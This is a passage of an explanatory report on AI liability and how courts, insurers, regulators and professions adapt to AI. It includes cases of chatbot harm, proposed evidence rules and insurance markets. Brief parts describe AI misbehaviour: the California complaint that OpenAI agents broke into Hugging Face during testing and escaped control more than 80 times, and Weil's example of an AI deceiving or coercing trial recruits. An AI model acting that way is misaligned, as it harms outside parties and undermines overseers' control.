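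Performance has to be checked again for each new model. Epic's second version needed its own outside study, and each hospital needed its own alarm setting. A clean record for one model is weak evidence about a replacement that works differently, and a regulator has to check each correction separately. The main thing developers can reuse is knowledge of past failures. Once investigators know that a driverless car has passed a stopped school bus, developers can test every later version in the same situation.

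How quickly these repeated checks finish depends on the permanent arrangements. Showing that a medical AI fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. A hospital with 1,000 suitable cases a month would need two and a half years, and its supplier would probably replace the model several times before then. Thirty such hospitals sharing their results could finish in a month. The model could still do badly at one hospital despite a good combined result, as the sepsis results show, so each hospital would also need its own smaller check.

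## Who is liable when an AI system causes harm?

Liability law determines who must compensate people hurt by an AI system, and it gives companies a financial reason to prevent that harm. Monitoring can find a faulty system, but it doesn't compensate the people already hurt.

Most American injury claims rest on *negligence*, or failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, a defendant must pay however careful they were. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay anyone the animal hurts. *Product liability* makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products. It is strict for manufacturing faults, so a manufacturer can be liable even if only one brake in a million is badly made. American courts usually judge faults in a design or its warnings by whether a safer version was reasonable,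 which is close to negligence. Most AI mistakes would probably count as design faults, since every copy of a model is the same.

### The wrong injection

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to turn doctors' notes into bookings. The agent confuses two patients called Lee and books the one with diabetes for a steroid injection meant for the other. The injection raises her blood sugar so much that she spends a week in hospital.

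The model's developer points out that its terms forbid unsupervised medical use. The software vendor, which built the agent on that model, blames an update the developer made the week before. The clinic says the doctor should have checked the patient's record, and the doctor says the screen showed a confirmed order.

In a negligence claim, Ms Lee has to show that at least one of them was careless and that the carelessness injured her. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

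B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. The clinic had switched off a step in which a nurse confirmed each booking, at a cost of $5. If that check would prevent one injury in 50,000 bookings, and the average injury costs $400,000, it prevents $8 of harm per booking, so the clinic was negligent. If it would prevent only one in 100,000, the figure is $4 and the clinic was not. Ms Lee would then get nothing from the clinic for skipping the check, though her injury is just as bad. With a new agent, nobody knows which figure is right.

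The doctor is the easiest person to sue, because courts have long judged whether doctors took reasonable care. The clinic normally has to pay for its employees' negligence too. Ms Lee would find it much harder to prove a case against the developer or vendor, since she would need their test records and there is little precedent on what a careful AI company does.

Under strict liability, an injured person wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but American courts reserve it mainly for unusually dangerous activities, and booking appointments isn't one. Even if a legislature extended strict liability to AI agents, someone would have to decide who is liable for an agent's actions. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, suggests that the company hosting a model and the customer using it could be jointly liable. The injured person could then collect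 the full amount from either, and the two would have to settle how to divide it.

In a product liability claim, she has to show that the agent is a product and that it was defective. She could bring the claim against the vendor and perhaps the developer, but usually not against the clinic or the doctor, because they provide a service.

| Party | What she could try to prove in negligence | Position under the EU's new product rules |
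|---|---|---|
| Developer | It skipped reasonable tests of the update | Liable if the model was a defective component |
| Vendor | It sold an agent that didn't verify patients' identities | Liable if the agent was defective |
| Clinic | It switched off a worthwhile check | Usually not liable, unless it substantially modified the agent or sold it under its own name |
| Doctor | They gave the injection without checking the record | Not liable |

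The four can also shift the cost among themselves by contract. A small clinic has little bargaining power against a large developer, so it may have to pay for a fault it could not see or fix.

### From a broken wheel to strict liability

American courts took decades to settle similar questions about cars. In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue a manufacturer for negligence only if they had bought the product directly from it. Car buyers bought from dealers, so they generally had no claim against the manufacturer.

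Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick argued that it owed him nothing because he had bought the car from a dealer. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it expects to use a product that would be dangerous if carelessly made. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but it was still liable because a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. A vendor that builds an agent on another company's model is in much the same position, except that it can't inspect a model as easily as Buick could inspect a wheel.

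The ruling applied only in New York, and other states followed one at a time, including Massachusetts in 1946. Injured drivers still had to prove negligence, which was difficult when the evidence was inside the manufacturer's factory. In 1944, the California judge Roger Traynor argued in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle that manufacturers should be liable even without proof of fault, but his colleagues decided the case on other grounds. California's highest court adopted his view in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a home woodworking machine. An influential summary of American law recommended the rule two years later, and most states then adopted it.

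Courts took 47 years to move from *MacPherson* to strict product liability. Judges can change the law only when a suitable case reaches them, many cases settle first, and each state has its own courts. None of this depends on how fast the technology improves, so AI cases could face similar delays.

### Europe's new product rules

Legislators can move faster. The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, just over four years after the Commission proposed it. It covers only products that reach the market after that date.

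Under the directive, makers must pay for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property or data, even if they were not careless. They can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as they control the software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The rules on evidence would probably help Ms Lee most. Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the agent was defective or that the defect caused her injury, the court can also presume either point once she shows that it is likely. The vendor can still try to prove otherwise.

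Financial losses are a large gap in coverage. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses, and JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its own agent. Discrimination by itself isn't covered either. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people claim for some of these harms. They would still have had to prove fault, but courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output.

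The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while centre-right members said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development too. The product rules don't cover these stages, because they apply only once a company has put a product on the market or into service.

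National governments can also be late in putting a directive into law. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. An EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country passes its own law, so an Austrian patient may have to wait longer for the new rights.

### Chatbot cases in American courts

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge let product liability claims proceed if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle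 suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The settlements left no verdict on whether the chatbot was defective.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, raises the problem of proving causation. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer responded that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", as ThePrint reports. A jury would have to decide what would have happened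 without the chatbot, which can't be determined from chat logs alone.

Other cases concern medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Unlike Ms Lee, a patient who relies on a chatbot at home may have no clinic or doctor to sue.

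*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California courts have combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into one proceeding. This should make rulings more consistent, but a federal case can still run alongside it. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man's suicide while a state court considered whether ChatGPT had contributed to his killing of his mother (Daily Journal, 2026).

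States have also sued, starting with Florida in June 2026, whose claims included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states followed in October, mainly accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. Nine state courts may now consider similar claims, each under its own state's law.

### Driver assistance and automated hiring

Some driver-assistance cases have reached jury verdicts. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon. It held the driver, who had taken his eyes off the road to look for his phone, 67% responsible. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would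 appeal. California juries had cleared the company in two Autopilot cases in 2023, so the Miami verdict doesn't show that makers of driver assistance usually lose.

Evidence was also a problem in the Tesla case. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but the victims' side hired an expert who recovered it from the car's computer. Few patients could afford to hire an expert to recover data from a clinic's software.

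A major question about hiring software has been whether an applicant can sue the vendor as well as the employer. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software. In May 2025, the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated. Employers' liability is more settled. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants.

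### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

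California's suit against OpenAI relies on a law against unfair business practices and on *public nuisance*, rather than on a claim for compensation for an injured customer. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. This legal basis lets the state challenge testing inside the company, before there is a product to call defective. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

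California's complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements. California's demands that OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under a court order matter more than these penalties.

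### State and federal bills

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. The developer, vendor and clinic in Ms Lee's case could still blame each other.

Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would change her case in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers under federal law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. In 2026, senators from both parties proposed civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

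### Why insurers find AI hard to price

An insurer usually sets a price from past claims. If 10,000 clinics together make 50 claims a year for scheduling errors, and each claim costs $200,000, the expected cost is $1,000 per clinic. The insurer then adds something for expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year.

Suppose 200 clinics have used an AI agent for a year without a claim. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% a year, so the expected cost could be anywhere from nearly nothing to $3,000 per clinic. The record may also be out of date if the vendor has since replaced the model. And because the clinics share one model, a bad update could injure patients at all of them in the same week. Insurers can survive many unrelated claims more easily than thousands with the same cause.

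Older policies often don't mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for harm it didn't factor into the premium. In response, some insurers have begun excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to others. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover claims against company directors and professional advisers. It applies to almost any use of AI.

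Other companies see a market for AI insurance. In April 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded by people from the AI and insurance industries, links its cover to audits against its own safety standard, much as boiler insurers combined cover with inspection. But an AI audit is only useful if the auditors know which faults lead to claims, something boiler inspectors eventually had decades of explosions to learn from.

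### Can liability replace detailed rules?

Supporters of liability point out that legislators don't know how to make an AI agent safe and the companies building agents know more. If a company must pay for all the harm its agent does, it has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, including ones no legislator would think of. A court can also apply a general duty of care to a kind of harm nobody foresaw when the law was written.

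Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change companies' behaviour even before a verdict. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raine family sued, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Both companies were also under pressure from the press and politicians, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause.

Liability can also discourage useful products. Lawsuits drove several American vaccine makers out of the market in the 1980s, and Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund paid for by a tax on each dose. Kahn warns that strict liability for AI could reduce open-source development. Developers who publish their models can't control what people do with them, and few volunteers could afford to pay for any resulting harm.

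Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $10 billion to cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $25 billion of expected harm. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so it saves only $2.5 billion in expected liability and has no financial reason to act. Much smaller claims can exceed what a weaker company can pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cited high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities" as causes. In a bankruptcy, lenders whose loans are backed by the company's assets usually collect first, and injured people share what remains with other creditors.

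Compulsory insurance is one remedy. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident's damages exceed their coverage. Together, these provide about $16 billion. A similar scheme for AI would guarantee some money for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But a scheme of that size would cover less than 1% of a $5 trillion disaster, and insurers would have little claims history for setting premiums.

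Compulsory insurance could help more with disputes over who was at fault. Under a 2018 British law, when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If clinics had to carry similar insurance for AI agents, the insurer could pay Ms Lee while the companies argued about the update. But this wouldn't resolve a case like Raine's, where the dispute is over whether the AI caused the harm at all.

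Waiting for courts to set precedents weakens deterrence most if AI advances quickly. A company that expects to build transformative AI in three years may not worry about a ruling that could take ten. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. Uncertainty can make a cautious company more careful, but a bold one may bet that it won't have to pay damages. Legislators could shorten the delay by deciding now who is liable and what records companies must keep, as the EU has partly done.

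### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes using tort law to deter AI disasters that no court could deal with afterwards. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for compulsory insurance and strict liability for harm from the dangerous features of advanced AI. He would also let courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The trial injures some of them, but a more capable system with the same fault might have done far worse.

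Suppose an incident costs its victims $2 million, and a court finds that releasing the system created a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 million, but the company would probably never pay for the disaster if it happened. Weil proposes that courts charge companies for this kind of risk in cases where the actual harm was limited. If the company could expect only one such case, it would pay the full $100 million on top of the $2 million in compensation. If it could expect ten, it would pay about $10 million in each, on top of compensation. This would give developers a financial reason to prevent the disaster while courts can still make them pay.

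American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would drop that requirement. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The $100 million in this example is 50 times the compensation, so the company would have strong grounds to appeal.

The size of the award also depends on a probability that experts dispute. If one witness estimates the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 1 million, the jury must choose between $1 billion and $1 million. A rough estimate could still be better than the present approach, which effectively charges nothing for the largest risks. But large awards would give companies a reason to hide near misses, which regulators need to hear about. Legislators could counter this by setting lower damages for incidents a company reports promptly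 and much higher damages for those it conceals.

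## How do courts, agencies and professions adapt to AI?

Compensating victims is one of several ways to limit the harm from a technology that people already use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines *adaptation* as reducing harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. It describes three kinds of adaptation. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, *defence* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage once it has succeeded.

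Criminals can clone a manager's voice and phone an employee to demand an urgent payment. They need an account to receive the money, so banks can help prevent this fraud by making it harder to open accounts under false names. The company can protect itself by calling the manager back on a known number before paying. After a payment, a bank can freeze the money or refund the victim. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many victims of payment scams up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to prevent further scams.

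Each kind of adaptation reduces a different part of the total:

expected losses = attempts × share that succeed × average loss

If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the losses are $5 million. If AI triples the attempts and doubles the success rate, losses rise to $30 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate or the loss per success would reduce that to $15 million, and halving all three would reduce it to $3.75 million. In practice these factors affect each other, since criminals who succeed less often may try more often.

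Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. Knowing what to do is often not enough, because institutions may lack money or skill and governments may fail to coordinate. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, discusses the time available to prepare for criminals and terrorists using AI. She calls it the *adaptation buffer* and defines it as the time between when a capability first appears in the leading models and when it becomes widely available.

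The buffer is limited because matching an existing capability gets cheaper, even as building the best model gets more expensive. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. The buffer would end much sooner if someone published a capable model for anyone to download.

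Toner argues that trying to permanently stop a dangerous capability from spreading would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would eventually fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, although uranium is a physical material that inspectors can track. But Toner supports short delays in releasing powerful models openly. Better forecasts also help because they let defenders start earlier.

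An adaptation buffer ends when attackers can get a capability, which can happen long before AI does half of knowledge work and Alexander's diffusion gap ends. Slow diffusion can even make the buffer less useful. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, but a water company that takes three years to replace its software can't finish within an 18-month buffer.

Toner does not claim that adaptation will always be fast enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much more dangerous. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, since people have never adapted to machines more capable than themselves.

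### Invented citations

Courts responded quickly when lawyers began filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had made up. In June 2023, a New York federal court imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, an early entry in Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. Lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, so the court didn't need a new law.

By November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 decisions worldwide that dealt with invented material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't think invented citations are a major problem overall.

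Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, the total includes about 940 decisions from before 2026. The database held only 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The recent quarters will probably grow too.

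Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In the lawyers' cases that included a payment, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These payments include other parties' legal fees as well as penalties.

Some lawyers have lost the right to practise, at least temporarily. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months over a brief with invented content and false statements about using AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals suspended him too within a month (*Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, 2026). Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended another lawyer in November for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases,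 Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). In Britain, a tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to check AI-assisted submissions (Dino, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, 2026).

The threat of suspension doesn't affect people without a lawyer, who account for most of the American cases. Courts can fine them or dismiss their claims, but many use AI because they can't afford legal help. Software that checks whether each cited case exists would probably help them more. It would be less useful when the case is real but doesn't support the argument.

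Courts disagree about whether they need special rules for AI. One American state now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But a federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan to issue standing orders about AI and will rely on sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

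### A federal rule on AI evidence

Changing the rules of evidence takes much longer. Suppose a police officer runs a facial recognition search and tells a jury that the software matched the defendant to a photograph, but doesn't know how the software works. If a human expert had made the comparison, the judge would first have had to check that the expert's methods were reliable. It isn't clear that the same requirement applies to the software.

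Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap in American federal courts by holding such output to the same standards as expert testimony. The table shows its progress, with dates from Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) and Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

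| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The advisory committee starts studying AI evidence |
| November 2024 | It agrees to develop rules |
| May and June 2025 | It recommends publishing a draft, and its parent committee approves |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | The public comments on the draft |
| May and June 2026 | Both committees decide not to proceed yet |

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings on its draft rule for "machine-generated" evidence and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). A few people thought it was too early for a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that prosecutors and litigants were already presenting AI evidence without experts. Most thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much. The committee then rewrote the rule to cover only AI (Advisory Committee on Evidence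 Rules, 2026). It would normally require an expert to explain the system, but a judge could accept other proof, such as good validation tests, in exceptional circumstances.

The revised text would need another round of public comment. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. That would be at least six years after the committee began its work. The rule may never be adopted, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials in November as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

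The committee has also drafted a rule on *deepfakes*, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. Currently, someone who offers a video as evidence needs only enough support for a jury to find it genuine, and a witness who was there can usually provide that. Under the draft, if the opponent presented real evidence of fabrication, and not just a claim that the video was fake, the side offering it would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

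In a Federal Judicial Center survey in January 2026, only 15 of 931 federal judges said that someone had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). This count can't include fakes that nobody noticed. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings had led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI made them.

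OpenAI's policy counsel told the committee in October that she didn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future. Brinsa argues that courts will therefore rely more on records of how someone made and stored a file. This would favour companies with good records over, say, a tenant whose only proof is a video forwarded by a neighbour.

The Canadian Judicial Council has published guidance on how existing principles of evidence apply to possible deepfakes (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). Judges can use the guidance immediately, but it isn't binding, so two courts could still treat the same video differently.

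### Can regulators test what they oversee?

An agency that can't test an AI system has to trust the system's maker or wait for someone else to find the faults, as university researchers did with Epic's sepsis alarm. Testing requires skilled people, suitable data and the legal power to get access to the system.

Official reviews have found gaps in regulators' preparation for AI. In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how American financial regulators oversee AI. It found that the National Credit Union Administration had only limited guidance on managing the risks of models and no authority to examine the technology companies that credit unions rely on. The auditors had first urged Congress to consider granting that authority in 2015. In Britain, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2024 that the £10 million the government had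 offered to prepare regulators for AI was "clearly insufficient".

Government AI institutes can supply some of the missing skill. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to test leading models for dangerous abilities. Bernardi and colleagues noted in May 2024 that the institute had lacked access to frontier models before release. By the end of that year, it and its American counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Regulators can also use the British institute's free testing software.

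These institutes mostly study what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. A health regulator needs to know whether a product built on the model works for patients in a particular hospital. An institute can teach the regulator how to design a test, but the regulator still needs patient data, medical judgement and the authority to act on the result.

### Who signs, and who learns the job

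Professions still mostly hold the person who signs the work responsible for it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI and says that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Using a specialist product does not excuse lawyers from this responsibility. Vaquill describes a 2026 case in which a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool offered with the legal research service Westlaw, and the court warned that the risk of errors remained.

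A signature protects clients only if the signer has time to check the work. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, one person can do 32 in an eight-hour day. If an employer expects that person to approve 200 AI-drafted documents a day, the signer can't properly review most of them and is there to take the blame for errors. Professional bodies could limit how much one person may sign, or require firms to check a sample of approved work for errors.

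Engineering has a similar problem. American engineers may generally put their seal only on plans they prepared or directly supervised. State boards wrote this rule with junior colleagues in mind, and an engineer can question them at each stage. It is less clear what counts as supervising a model that produces a complete design in minutes.

AI has also made it harder to tell what students can do without it. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, an international body, announced that it would stop most remote exams from March 2026 because of cheating. Many universities have brought back handwritten and oral exams. These exams show what students know without AI, but not whether they can spot its mistakes, which may be a large part of their job. Schools could also test this, for example by asking students to find hidden errors in an AI-written contract.

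Experienced professionals may lose skills too. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared different patients at different times, so other changes may have contributed. If using AI did weaken doctors' skills, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch AI's mistakes has to make sure they keep practising without it.

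### What late-adopting countries can copy

Countries that adopt AI later can learn from accidents elsewhere. They can copy reporting forms, test questions and lists of known faults almost for free. Their regulators can also rely on decisions by larger agencies abroad, as the World Health Organization encourages medicines regulators to do.

Copying another country's approval works less well when a system's performance depends on local conditions. Epic's sepsis model gave very different results even among American hospitals, so approval in the United States is little evidence of how a similar tool would perform in a rural clinic abroad with different patients and incomplete records. Someone has to test it there, in the local languages. The clinic's country also needs an official who can order the clinic to stop using the tool, and a court where an injured patient can bring a claim.

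How well courts adapt to AI depends partly on basic public records. Robert reports that Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States because court information is more accessible there. If a country doesn't publish its judgments, neither judges there nor software can easily check whether a cited case exists. Putting court decisions online would be useful however AI develops.

### Can AI speed up adaptation?

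AI can already draft rules, summarise public comments and check citations. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to help write and amend laws, and expected this to make law-making 70% faster. Unelected rulers approve its federal laws without a contested vote in an elected parliament, so drafting may account for more of the delay there than in most democracies.

Much of the delay to Rule 707 comes from the usual rulemaking calendar. After the advisory committee publishes a draft in August, the public has six months to comment. The committee, its parent committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court then vote in turn, and Congress has until December of the second year after publication to object. This takes 28 months even if the first draft needs no changes. Some of those months may be unnecessary, but the people a rule affects need time to read it, test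 it against their own cases and object.

AI can reduce the work each case takes but also increase the number of cases. A court that receives and decides 1,000 cases a month might spend 40% of its time on research and drafting. If AI halves that time, the court can decide 1,250 cases a month. But if AI also makes it easier to sue and filings rise by 30%, to 1,300, the backlog grows by 50 cases a month.

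Letting AI decide cases would save more time but raises the question of consent. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. A human reviews its decisions, and both sides must agree to use it. A defendant facing prison has made no such agreement, and a government that wanted AI to decide criminal cases would have to change the law and perhaps the constitution. Precedent would still develop slowly, because courts would have to wait for suitable cases.

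Institutions can still do some of the slow work early. The evidence committee is refining its deepfake rule now so that it will have a text ready if fakes become common. The rule would still normally have to go through the 28-month calendar. Congress could skip that process by enacting the rule itself, as it did in 1994 with rules on evidence of earlier sexual assaults, but its members would have to agree that the courts needed it.

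## Does slow diffusion justify long-horizon safety work if powerful AI comes soon?

*Long-horizon work* is safety or governance work that takes many years to produce results, such as training inspectors or building a new agency. If transformative AI arrives in three years and then takes another ten to spread through the economy, a six-year project started now would be ready for most of that spread. Someone who considers only the arrival date may see little reason to start it.

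One reason to start long-horizon safety work is that much of the harm from a technology grows with its use, as road deaths did when Americans bought cars. AI now assists with only about 6% of American work hours, so most of the harm from its everyday use is probably still to come.

Institutions also take a long time to build. Britain will have taken about nine years to go from its first review of self-driving law to working rules. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the legal research institute LawAI, assumes that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that the institutions to govern it will take years to build. It concludes that society can't wait until the AI arrives to start building them. This is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that the institutions would be ready in time.

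### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy aim in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay is *resilience*, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. For AI, they want society to make harm less likely after a shock and less severe if it happens. If thieves stole a powerful model, for example, their ability to cut off a town's water would depend on whether the water company had fixed its software and could run its pumps by hand.

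No single agency can arrange protection for all the systems that need it, because thousands of organisations own them. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals include defending a free press, setting up early warning systems, building technical expertise in government and giving whistleblowers legal protection. They expect all of these measures to help however AI develops.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour spreading out control of AI through open models, competition between developers and more than one regulator. If most products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. But they accept that spreading out control could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, so they recommend it only cautiously.

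Slow diffusion gives people extra years to learn what goes wrong before they depend heavily on AI, but those years help little if nobody uses them. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

### Gradual disempowerment

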